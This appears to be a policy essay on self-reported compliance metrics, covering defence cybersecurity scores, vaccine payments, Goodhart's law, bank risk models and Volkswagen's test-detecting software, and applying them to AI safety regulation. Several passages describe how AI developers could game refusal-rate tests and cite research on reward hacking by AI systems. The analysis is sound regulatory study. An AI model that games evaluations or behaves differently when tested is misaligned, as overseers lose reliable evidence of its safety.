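MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, which meant it had lost 6 of the 313 points it could lose. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its real score was -142, which meant it had lost 252.

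MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the Pentagon's system for another 11 months. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company admitted these facts when it settled the False Claims Act case in March 2025. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment gave a lower one.

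The admitted facts don't show whether anyone at MORSECORP knew in January 2021 that 104 was wrong. A company is supposed to base its score on a written security plan, and until that month MORSECORP had no consolidated plan for each of its systems. It may have guessed. But from July 2022 it knew that an expert's score was 246 points lower, and it kept the higher one.

The Pentagon's database had no way to detect the error. Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, brought the case by filing a complaint in January 2023, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The law let Berich sue on the government's behalf, and he received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement.

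One bad score doesn't show how many others are wrong. The cases that reach court are mostly ones where an insider noticed a problem and was willing to sue, so they are probably worse than average. The DoD Office of Inspector General looked at the wider problem in 2019, before the Pentagon required scores. It chose 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and tested security at nine of them. GAO summarises the finding as inconsistent compliance, but the sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

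A survey from August 2026 provides broader but weaker evidence. CyberSheath, which commissioned it from Merrill Research, sells compliance services to contractors and so benefits if they are worried. The average reported score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while contractors' confidence in their scores fell significantly, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score, MeriTalk reports. Among those who had, about two-thirds were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

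Higher scores with less confidence could mean that companies were marking themselves more generously, or that they had fixed a lot of problems and learned in the process how hard the requirements are to interpret. The survey doesn't show which, because nobody checked the scores.

The government has continued to bring cases. On 3 November 2026, two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over alleged failings that included inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government did not identify any specific cyberattack or data breach. A company can therefore pay millions over a false security score, which is only a proxy for security, even if nothing has been stolen.

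It is unclear how far this example applies to AI. Defence contractors work from a fixed public list of 110 requirements, so a consultant can go through the same list and show that a score is wrong. Most AI safety tests have no comparable list. Most defence contractors are also small businesses, and some of their errors must come from a lack of expertise. A leading AI developer would be less likely to get its own score so badly wrong by accident, but it would be much better at finding a favourable test. The example shows that a very large error stayed on file for more than two years despite a clear standard and the threat of a fraud case, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI developers would misreport.

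### The Pentagon's retreat from outside checks

The Pentagon had already decided that self-assessment wasn't enough. In 2020 it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for confirming that contractors had really met the requirements. After complaints about cost and complexity, it settled on three levels in 2024:

| Level | Security requirements | Who assesses the company | Position since July 2026 |
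|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year | In force |
| 2, more sensitive information | 110 | The company itself, every three years | In force |
| 2, where that information is defence-related | 110 | An accredited outside firm, every three years | Suspended |
| 3, the most critical of that information | 134 | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years | Suspended |

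At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements.

The self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, outside certification was due to follow a year later, then Level 3 in 2027 and the full programme in 2028. The Pentagon suspended the outside certification requirement on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start.

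*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), from the Department of War (the Department of Defense's new name under President Trump), argues that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department kept the self-assessments and promised "select government-led assessments" in the meantime. Officials must also remove the outside certification requirement from existing contracts, either before they next extend a contract or at its next routine amendment, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

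The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. The task force has since outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

The first phase had also introduced a pass mark of 88 points out of 110 for companies that assess themselves at Level 2. Only minor gaps may remain, and the company has 180 days to close them. With the outside checks gone, these contracts now have almost the same kind of condition as the invented 95% rule for chatbots. The average score in the CyberSheath survey was 51, well short of 88, so many companies have a strong reason to report higher scores.

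Cost is a serious objection to outside checks. The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. About three-quarters of its suppliers are small businesses. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, describes a quote of just under $200,000 to get through Level 2. But that price included preparation and any repairs needed to pass, as well as the assessor's fee, so some of it was for security the company would have needed anyway to meet the requirements.

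Lattie wanted the Pentagon to mark sensitive information more clearly, so that fewer companies would need the expensive checks. He did not ask it to lower its standards. Clearer marking seems better than dropping outside checks altogether, because it keeps them for the companies whose data matters most.

There also might not be enough assessors. GAO found in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage. The Pentagon could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers might undermine the programme's purpose.

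The body that accredits the assessors made the strongest defence of outside certification, in which it has an obvious interest. In *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC*, Travis argues that nothing can substitute for third-party verification and that self-assessment by defence contractors has already failed. The MORSECORP case gives some support to the claim that self-assessment has failed. The claim that third-party verification has no substitute is harder to test, because the Pentagon stopped the main phase of outside certification before it began, so nobody can yet compare the security of companies with and without it.

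### Payments for vaccinated children

Gavi paid for something much closer to the outcome. Starting in 2000, it offered poorer countries $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine, known as DTP3. Countries received some money in advance, and later payments depended on how far the number of vaccinated children had risen above a baseline. Governments took the numbers from their own records. Clinics counted the children they vaccinated and sent the totals through district offices to the health ministry.

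In *Tracking Progress towards Universal Childhood Immunisation and the Impact of Global Initiatives*, Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008) compared those official figures with household surveys. Survey interviewers visit a sample of homes and check each child's vaccination card or, if there is no card, ask the mother. The researchers used the surveys to estimate DTP3 coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. They then tested whether the gap between official and survey figures changed when a country joined Gavi's payment scheme, allowing for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes over time.

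The gap between official reports and surveys widened. In the 51 countries that had received payments by 2006, official reports implied that 13.9 million additional children had been immunised, while the surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 million to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, the survey figure would have justified payments of about $150 million, but Gavi had paid $289 million. That is about $39 for each additional child in the surveys, nearly twice the $20 rate. The money may still have been well spent.

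Gavi's auditors visited a sample of clinics and districts to check whether written records supported the totals that governments reported. A country needed records for at least 80% of the doses to collect its reward. This kind of audit can catch a district office that adds doses to its total, but not a clinic that records a vaccination it never gave, because the record will match the report.

Part of the gap may have more innocent explanations. Parents forget doses and lose cards, so surveys can miss children who were vaccinated. Clinics may count a child twice or include children outside the right age group. Some countries may also have used Gavi's money to improve their records, which would have raised the official numbers because clinics were recording more of the doses they gave. But parents' forgetfulness doesn't easily explain why the gap grew when the payments started.

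Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, tested the innocent explanations in African countries by comparing DTP3, which Gavi's scheme paid for, with the measles vaccine, which it did not. The same clinics gave both vaccines, and the same surveys asked about both, so general problems with records or memory should have affected the two in much the same way. After the payments began, the gap between reported coverage and survey results grew for DTP3 relative to measles. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that the scheme led countries to overstate DTP3 coverage by about 5%.

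The 5% overstatement and the near doubling of payments come from studies that cover different countries and use different methods, but much of the contrast arises because funders paid for the increase in vaccinations rather than the total. Suppose a country vaccinated 400,000 children in its baseline year and now reports 500,000, when the true figure is 475,000. It has overstated its total by about 5%, but it is paid for 100,000 additional children instead of 75,000, which is a third too much. The same overstatement would distort the payment more if the real improvement were smaller. A funder that rewarded AI developers for improving a safety score would have the same problem.

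Sandefur and Glassman also looked at schools, where the government itself seems to have been misled. Several African countries replaced school fees with per-pupil government grants, and official enrolment figures then diverged from survey estimates. Schools had a reason to report more pupils, and ministries passed the numbers on. Something similar could happen inside an AI company if a team's bonus or launch date depended on a test result. The executive who signed the report might believe a figure that someone further down had made look better.

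The vaccine case is in one way more troubling than the defence case, because the count was inflated even though it measured very nearly what Gavi wanted to pay for, which was vaccinated children. Replacing a weak proxy, such as a security score, with a measure closer to the outcome makes it harder to score well without doing any good, but it doesn't stop anyone from reporting a false number.

Gavi dealt with governments that gathered their figures from thousands of clinics, so the size of its gap is weak evidence of what a handful of AI companies would do. Gavi also had a source of evidence that AI funders lack, because researchers could visit families without going through the clinics. An AI funder could ask for a random sample of real conversations and pay someone else to read them, but the developer or deployer holds those conversations and users expect them to stay private.

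Sampling also works best for common events. Most children get vaccinated, so a survey of a few thousand households can give a good estimate of the vaccination rate. If a model gave serious help with a weapon in one conversation out of ten million, a sample of a few thousand conversations would almost certainly miss it.

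## Why would a safety metric become less informative once access depends on it?

Official vaccination figures diverged further from household survey results once Gavi began paying for increases in the official figures. In the 1970s, economists and psychologists described the general pattern in which a measure becomes less informative once rewards depend on it. This can happen even when nobody reports a false number.

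### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship broke down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it held up for narrow money. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the new policy itself, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates.

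Other countries had similar trouble, usually worst with whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its guide. In 1975 Goodhart joked about this in a footnote to a conference paper. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the usual wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Taken literally, this version is too strong. The surveys still found millions more vaccinated children in the countries Gavi paid, so the inflated reports were at least right that vaccination had increased.

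Those who set a target may also have a reason to overlook its failure. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart notes that authorities like to show they have met their targets, so they may be lenient with firms that manipulate the result. A regulator that had assured the public that every licensed chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests would have a similar reason to avoid examining the tests closely.

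The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a social statistic affects decisions, the more pressure people will put on it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law therefore predicts damage to the activity being measured as well as to the statistic. For example, when police departments are under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, a burglar may get a lighter sentence by confessing to a long list of old burglaries, perhaps including some committed by other people. This makes the statistics misleading and the sentencing unjust. A developer under pressure to raise its refusal rate might likewise end up with a chatbot that won't tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous.

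### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and the goal it stands for. All four could affect the hypothetical rule that permits a release only if the developer reports a refusal rate of at least 95%.

*Regressional* effects come from measurement error. A score is the true value plus some noise, so selecting models with high scores also favors models whose scores were raised by luck. Suppose the true refusal rates of many models average 90%, and both the true rates and the measurement errors have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 4 points. A model that scores 96% is 6 points above average, but half of that is probably luck, so its expected true rate is 93%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any imperfect measure, though a more accurate test reduces it.

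An *extremal* effect occurs when a relationship that holds over the normal range fails at the extremes. Among models that refuse between 50% and 90% of harmful requests, a higher rate may well mean less harm. But to get from 95% to 99%, a model might have to refuse anything that mentions a toxic chemical, and people with ordinary questions may then switch to a less careful competitor. Once nearly every model refuses blunt requests, most of the remaining harm will come from disguised ones, which the test may not include.

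The *causal* mechanism starts when someone intervenes to raise the metric. Suppose thorough safety training both raises a model's refusal rate and reduces the harm it does. The regulator notices that models with high refusal rates do less harm and, to help small developers, gives everyone a free filter that blocks well-known requests for help with weapons. Every model's refusal rate rises above 95%, but the training hasn't changed, so anyone who rephrases a request gets the same help as before. The regulator also can no longer tell from the scores which developers trained their models carefully.

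In *adversarial* cases, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. A developer that wants its permit could leave out the prompts its model tends to answer, or train the model on the test prompts. The developer might not consider that training cheating, since a conscientious company also fixes the failures a test reveals, but a real fix also works on requests outside the test.

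*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category in this classification covers too much and that regressional effects don't resemble what Goodhart was describing. Both objections seem fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their categories don't match the original discussion. But the distinctions are useful to a rule-maker because the mechanisms need different remedies. For instance, a bigger test reduces measurement error but doesn't stop a developer from picking its own prompts.

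Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it doesn't always make scores more informative. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which six AI developers compete while customers, funders and a regulator respond to published scores. When private tests replaced public ones, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction narrowed on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three.

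One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning. Its private version gave less credit for knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the developers had already concentrated on, so scores rose without any benefit to customers. Dave and colleagues decided in advance how the private tests would differ from the public ones. Their result is therefore a warning that secrecy can backfire, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how often that would happen.

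The damage from selection depends partly on how large the errors can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and look at the very highest scores. If the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the effect is weak because huge errors are extremely rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a similar case "benign". The score becomes less useful for telling the top scorers apart, but picking higher scores still improves the goal. If enormous errors are more common, the very highest scores can be associated with worse outcomes.

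These results don't carry over exactly to refusal rates, which can't exceed 100%, but something similar could happen. Suppose 95 developers test honestly and none scores above 98%, while five others train on the test prompts and score 99% regardless of how their models behave on other prompts. A regulator that admits everyone above 95% would admit those five along with many decent models, but a stricter regulator that admits only the top five would admit only the developers that trained on the test prompts.

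### Reporting the best of five honest tests

A developer can also inflate its figure without training on the test or saying anything false. Suppose its model's true refusal rate on the relevant requests is 91%. The staff write five equally reasonable sets of 50 prompts and run each set once, and the developer reports the best of the five results. With 50 prompts, each result has a standard error of about 4 points, so it typically misses the true rate by roughly that much in either direction.

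The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.163 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 4 points, this inflates the score by about 4.7 points, so the developer can expect to report nearly 96%. A single test would reach the 95% threshold about 16% of the time, but at least one of the five would reach it about 58% of the time.

Each additional test adds less inflation than the one before. The best of two results is on average 2.3 points too high, and the best of ten is 6.2 points too high. The inflation is smaller if the tests tend to err in the same direction, for example because they share prompts. If the correlation between any two results is 0.5, the best of five is about 3.3 points too high.

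Dave and colleagues built this habit into their simulation. Each developer is scored repeatedly, with some random error each time, and always publishes its highest score so far.

The average of the five tests is more informative than any one of them, with a standard error of only 1.8 points and no upward bias. A rule could therefore remove the inflation by requiring the developer to report every test it runs, or to say in advance which one will count. Enforcing such a rule is harder, because the regulator would have to find out about tests the developer never mentioned.

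### Work that the rule doesn't measure

Even a developer that reports every result honestly may respond to the rule by neglecting other safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker decides how to divide their effort, and the burden of working depends only on their total effort. If the employer pays more for a measurable task, the worker puts more effort into that task and less into the others.

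Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder on the basic skills in the test but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the employer can measure some of the work well.

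Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Five work on refusals, and five look for misuse by real users. The protection from each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of engineers doing it, because the first few find the easiest improvements. Total protection is √5 + √5, or about 4.5. If the 95% rule leads the developer to move three engineers to refusals, total protection falls to √8 + √2, or about 4.2, so the public is slightly less safe even though the score goes up.

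But the rule might lead the developer to hire three more engineers. With nine engineers on refusals and four on misuse, total protection would be √9 + √4, which is 5. The argument against the rule therefore depends on whether it mostly moves safety staff around or leads the company to hire more of them. A company with plenty of money could hire more, though good safety engineers may be hard to find.

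For a regulator, the equivalent of a fixed wage is to permit every release whatever the score, which seems unwise for a model that might help someone make a nerve agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, which is more practical. A regulator could similarly require a separate team for misuse, with a budget that doesn't depend on the refusal rate.

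*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same theory to AI systems themselves. In its model, training rewards the qualities that designers evaluate, and the system puts too little effort into the rest. Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse as systems use more tools, such as web browsers and email, because tools can also go wrong in combination. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so if the evaluation budget merely doubles, it will cover a smaller share of them. This assumes that each combination needs its own check. One realistic task can involve many tools, so coverage may shrink more slowly.

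### When silence is bad news

Another economic argument is that high stakes can make reports more informative. Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman, in work published the same year, argued that buyers will treat a seller's silence as a bad sign, which gives sellers a reason to disclose even mediocre results.

Suppose five developers have refusal rates of 97%, 93%, 89%, 85% and 81%. Customers know these five figures but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume each developer's rate is the average, 89%, so the two best developers gain by publishing. The remaining three average 85%, so the developer with 89% publishes too. The last two average 83%, so the developer with 85% also has a reason to publish. Customers then know that the silent developer has 81%. Economists call this unravelling.

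An access condition can produce the same result by law, since a developer that submits no report gets no permit. But the argument depends on several assumptions:

- Customers can rely on what a developer discloses. If the developer with 81% could simply claim 97%, the reports would be worthless.
- Customers know that every developer has a result. If some developers never ran the test, one with a bad result can keep quiet and pass for one of them.
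- Disclosure costs little. A developer may have a good reason to withhold details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.
- Customers notice when a figure is missing and draw the right conclusion. Many will be too busy.

A developer that runs five tests and reports only the best result, a genuine 96%, avoids the suspicion that a missing score would raise. Customers have no reason to think the four worse tests exist. A developer that ran only one test would like to prove it, but it is hard to prove that no other tests took place. If a rule required a complete log of tests, a missing log would look as suspicious as a missing score, but an outsider would still have to check that the log was complete.

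### The proxy-compliance model

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, combine several of these ideas in a mathematical model. It shows how a developer could satisfy every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm. There are three steps:

1. The developer chooses how open its system is to inspection (its *auditability*) and how much work to put into reducing harm (*mitigation*).
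2. The customer sees both choices. It buys the system if auditability meets a fixed minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it.
3. Harm either occurs or doesn't. The regulator can penalise the developer for harm if there is usable evidence, which is more likely when auditability and monitoring are higher.

Monitoring costs the customer money, and it is worthwhile only if the evidence helps the customer recover its losses, for instance by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. A customer that has built its software and trained its staff around one AI model can't easily leave, so its threat is weak. In the formal model, a switching cost of *s* divides the share of losses the customer can recover by 1 + *s*, so the customer monitors less as the switching cost rises.

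The developer knows this when it makes its own choices. Going beyond the minimum auditability would cost money and make penalties more likely, so it meets the minimum and stops. Mitigation also costs money, but it reduces the chance of harm and therefore the expected penalty. The developer chooses this amount:

*e*\* = (*λF* / *k*ₑ) × (*H* + Δ)

Here *e*\* is mitigation, *λF* is the scale of the penalty, and *k*ₑ reflects how quickly mitigation becomes expensive. Δ is the developer's exposure to independent audits. *H* is the pressure that comes from auditability and the customer's monitoring:

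*H* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*) / (1 + *βm*)

In this formula, *t* is the minimum auditability and *m* is the amount of monitoring. *α* and *β* are how much each helps produce evidence. *H* is slightly larger than the chance of producing evidence, because a developer that does more mitigation also gives the customer less reason to monitor it. The developer stops adding mitigation once it has reduced the chance of harm to zero.

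Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance" when the developer exactly meets the minimum auditability but does less mitigation than would be best for society. In their worked example, the chance of harm without mitigation is 0.6 and the minimum auditability is 0.2. They set every other parameter to 1 except the switching cost and the exposure to audits.

| Setting | Switching cost | Audit exposure | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
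|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching cost, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching cost and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Auditability is 0.2 in all three settings, so a buyer that looked only at whether the developer met the requirement couldn't tell them apart.

### Four remedies

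Independent audits are the strongest single remedy in the model. They add directly to the developer's exposure, even if the customer does no monitoring. Burnat and Davidson prove that a strong enough audit eliminates proxy compliance at any switching cost. They also warn that an audit done mainly for appearances adds very little.

Greater portability makes it easier for customers to take their prompts, data and software to another developer. This makes their threat to leave more believable, so customers monitor more and the developer does more mitigation. The extra monitoring also uses resources, which could in principle outweigh the benefit.

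Mandatory incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the customer. Its effect in the model depends on the penalties and on how likely the regulator is to receive a usable report of an incident, so a legal duty that most companies ignore would change little.

Liability for outcomes makes the developer pay for the harm itself, so in the model, hiding evidence about the system doesn't help the developer. In practice it may help, because the injured person often has to prove things that the developer knows more about. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but the injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, and the developer may hold much of the evidence for the defect and the causal link.

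### How much depends on the assumptions

In the example, an audit exposure of about 0.42, less than half of what Burnat and Davidson used, would eliminate harm even with the high switching cost. Easier switching therefore contributes nothing to the zero in the table's third setting. With the same high switching cost, an exposure of just 0.2 would reduce expected harm to about 0.19, compared with 0.27 for easier switching alone.

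The model also makes a stranger assumption, that the customer can see how much mitigation the developer has done. Such a customer could refuse to buy from a developer that did too little, but in the model the purchase depends only on auditability. Real customers usually can't see this work and have to guess, so the developer can't reduce monitoring by doing more mitigation, and *H* falls to the plain chance of producing evidence. Expected harm in the first two settings then becomes about 0.39 and 0.33, instead of 0.37 and 0.27. Easier switching still reduces harm, but only by about two-thirds as much.

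Minimum requirements are still useful in the model, even though developers meet the minimum and stop. A higher minimum makes evidence easier to get and so increases mitigation. With a minimum of about 0.92, the developer in the example would eliminate harm without any independent audit.

That result doesn't support raising a pass mark for refusals from 95% to 98%. The minimum in the model applies to openness to inspection, and a developer can report a higher score without letting anyone see more of its evidence. A rule requiring developers to hand over their prompts, the AI system's answers and the log of every test would match the model more closely.

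The model also leaves out reputation and competition between developers, and it assumes everyone knows how risky the system is. A developer that expected to sell to the same customers for years might do more mitigation than the equation predicts, unless a cheaper rival forced it to cut costs. Burnat and Davidson present their numbers as an illustration, so readers can't use the table to estimate how much each remedy would reduce harm in practice.

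One testable prediction is that developers' own figures will move closer to outsiders' measurements if outsiders gain independent access to AI systems. Researchers couldn't test this simply by comparing industries with and without such access, because governments may give inspectors more power in industries that were riskier to begin with.

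## What happened when other industries were licensed on their own measurements?

In several industries, researchers have compared companies' own risk figures with outside evidence. Banks, carmakers and driverless-car companies all reported such figures to the authorities that decided whether they could lend, sell or drive.

### Banks that rated their own loans

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. For a long time, regulators set the requirement for each loan using broad categories. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks with approved models base the requirement on their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default.

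A lower estimate gave the loan a lower risk weight, the share of its value that counts towards the capital requirement. With a basic requirement of 8%, a €100 million loan needs €8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100%, but only €4 million at 50%.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) compared German banks' estimates of default rates with the defaults that followed. The estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so if a bank predicted a 2% default rate, the true rate would be 2.5% to 3%. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, yet they had lower risk weights.

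The financial crisis doesn't easily explain this pattern, though it surprised many honest forecasters too. Banks adopted the new approach at different times, so researchers could compare loans under both approaches in the same economy. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a closely related study of German credit data, found no such error in the default estimates for loans under the traditional approach, where a low estimate didn't reduce the capital requirement.

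The large banks that adopted the new approach also gained from it. Their capital charges fell, and Behn and colleagues found that these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the old approach.

### Backtesting and the output floor

Loan defaults can take years to appear, but a bank knows every day how much its traders have made or lost. Supervisors use those results to check the bank's own forecast of its trading losses, called value-at-risk or VaR. A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred.

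*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes how the Basel rules used this forecast. A bank's capital requirement for trading was its 99% VaR over ten days, multiplied by at least 3. The bank could therefore hold less capital by assuming calmer markets. To discourage this, supervisors backtested the forecasts by counting exceptions, the days on which losses exceeded the forecast, and raised the multiplier if there were too many.

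| Exceptions in the past year | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.0 |
| 5–9 | Yellow | Between 3.0 and 4.0 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.0 |

An accurate forecast should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. If exceptions occur independently, a bank with an accurate forecast has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, and a bank with twice the proper rate of exceptions has about a 44% chance of staying in it.

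The extra capital is also a mild penalty. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million but it reports $75 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it can expect about ten exceptions a year, enough for the red zone. Its requirement would then be 4 × $75 million, or $300 million, the same amount it would have held if it had reported honestly. Until the penalty is imposed, it holds a quarter less. Supervisors can penalize such a bank in other ways, but the multiplier alone gives it little reason to report honestly.

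Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations, covering 2002 to 2013, from large banks in the US, Canada and Europe. Accurate forecasts would have produced an average of 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, although their average for the whole period was 0.54, close to the expected figure.

To separate dishonesty from the effects of the crisis, the study compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the overall average. Banks short of capital gain the most from reporting less risk.

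To test whether those banks simply had worse models, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces many of the consequences of being in the yellow zone. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Their models seem unlikely to have differed that sharply in quality. Backtesting probably did discourage under-reporting, but mainly among banks still in the green zone.

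The under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, so a regulator relying on the reports would have had the least reliable figures during a crisis. An average taken over many years would have hidden this pattern.

The second repair, the output floor, limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The Basel Committee, the international body that writes these rules, agreed on it in 2017, and the EU has been phasing it in since 2025. A bank totals its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the regulators' standard formulas. When the floor is fully in force, the bank can't use a total below 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard formulas give €100 billion and its own models give €55 billion, it must hold capital against €72.5 billion.

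The floor works even if nobody proves that a model is wrong. But a bank whose true figure is €90 billion can still report €75 billion, and a bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold more capital than it needs. Behn and colleagues argue more generally that simpler, more transparent rules would improve financial stability more than further complexity would. An AI regulator could set a similar floor by requiring certain safeguards for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the developer's own tests showed.

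### The diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

US law limited diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. Carmakers generally ran the official tests themselves and sent the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which retested some models. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. A fixed test is fair because every car does the same thing, but engineers also know exactly when low emissions will count.

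Volkswagen's software checked for signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. It ran the emission controls properly during the test and turned them down on the road. Running them properly all the time would have had drawbacks, such as making some cars use more of the fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides. Checks on cars already in use relied on similar laboratory tests, so they didn't reveal the problem.

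Researchers exposed Volkswagen's fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars sold in America could achieve low emissions, according to CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that did the work. The project was small, with an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

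Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported the results. The team fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. They took one of the cars on a trip of nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. They also tested two of the three in a state laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*

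The two Volkswagens met the emissions standard in the laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times. Ordinary measurement error can't explain a difference that large.

The team tested the cars in spring 2013 and submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen offered a voluntary recall that December but didn't admit to the software until 3 September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The outside tests led regulators to question Volkswagen, but the company explained the results only under threat of losing access to the market.

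European regulators already had evidence of a wider problem. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data had a stake in the EU working group preparing on-road tests.

Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable emissions equipment, as well as the laboratory test. Traffic, weather and the exact route vary, so software can't follow a known schedule. The rule initially let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later 1.43 times, partly because portable equipment is less precise. Carmakers can still design a car for the range of temperatures and driving styles that the road test allows, but that range is much closer to normal driving than the laboratory test is.

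The new test did nothing about cars already on the road. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* identifies suspicious emissions in cars approved before the test began. The manufacturers themselves described how the emission controls in some of these cars work, and recent EU court rulings treat those methods as illegal. In the US, by contrast, the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on emissions tests and, a week later, told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for such software.

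### Driverless cars and the disengagement count

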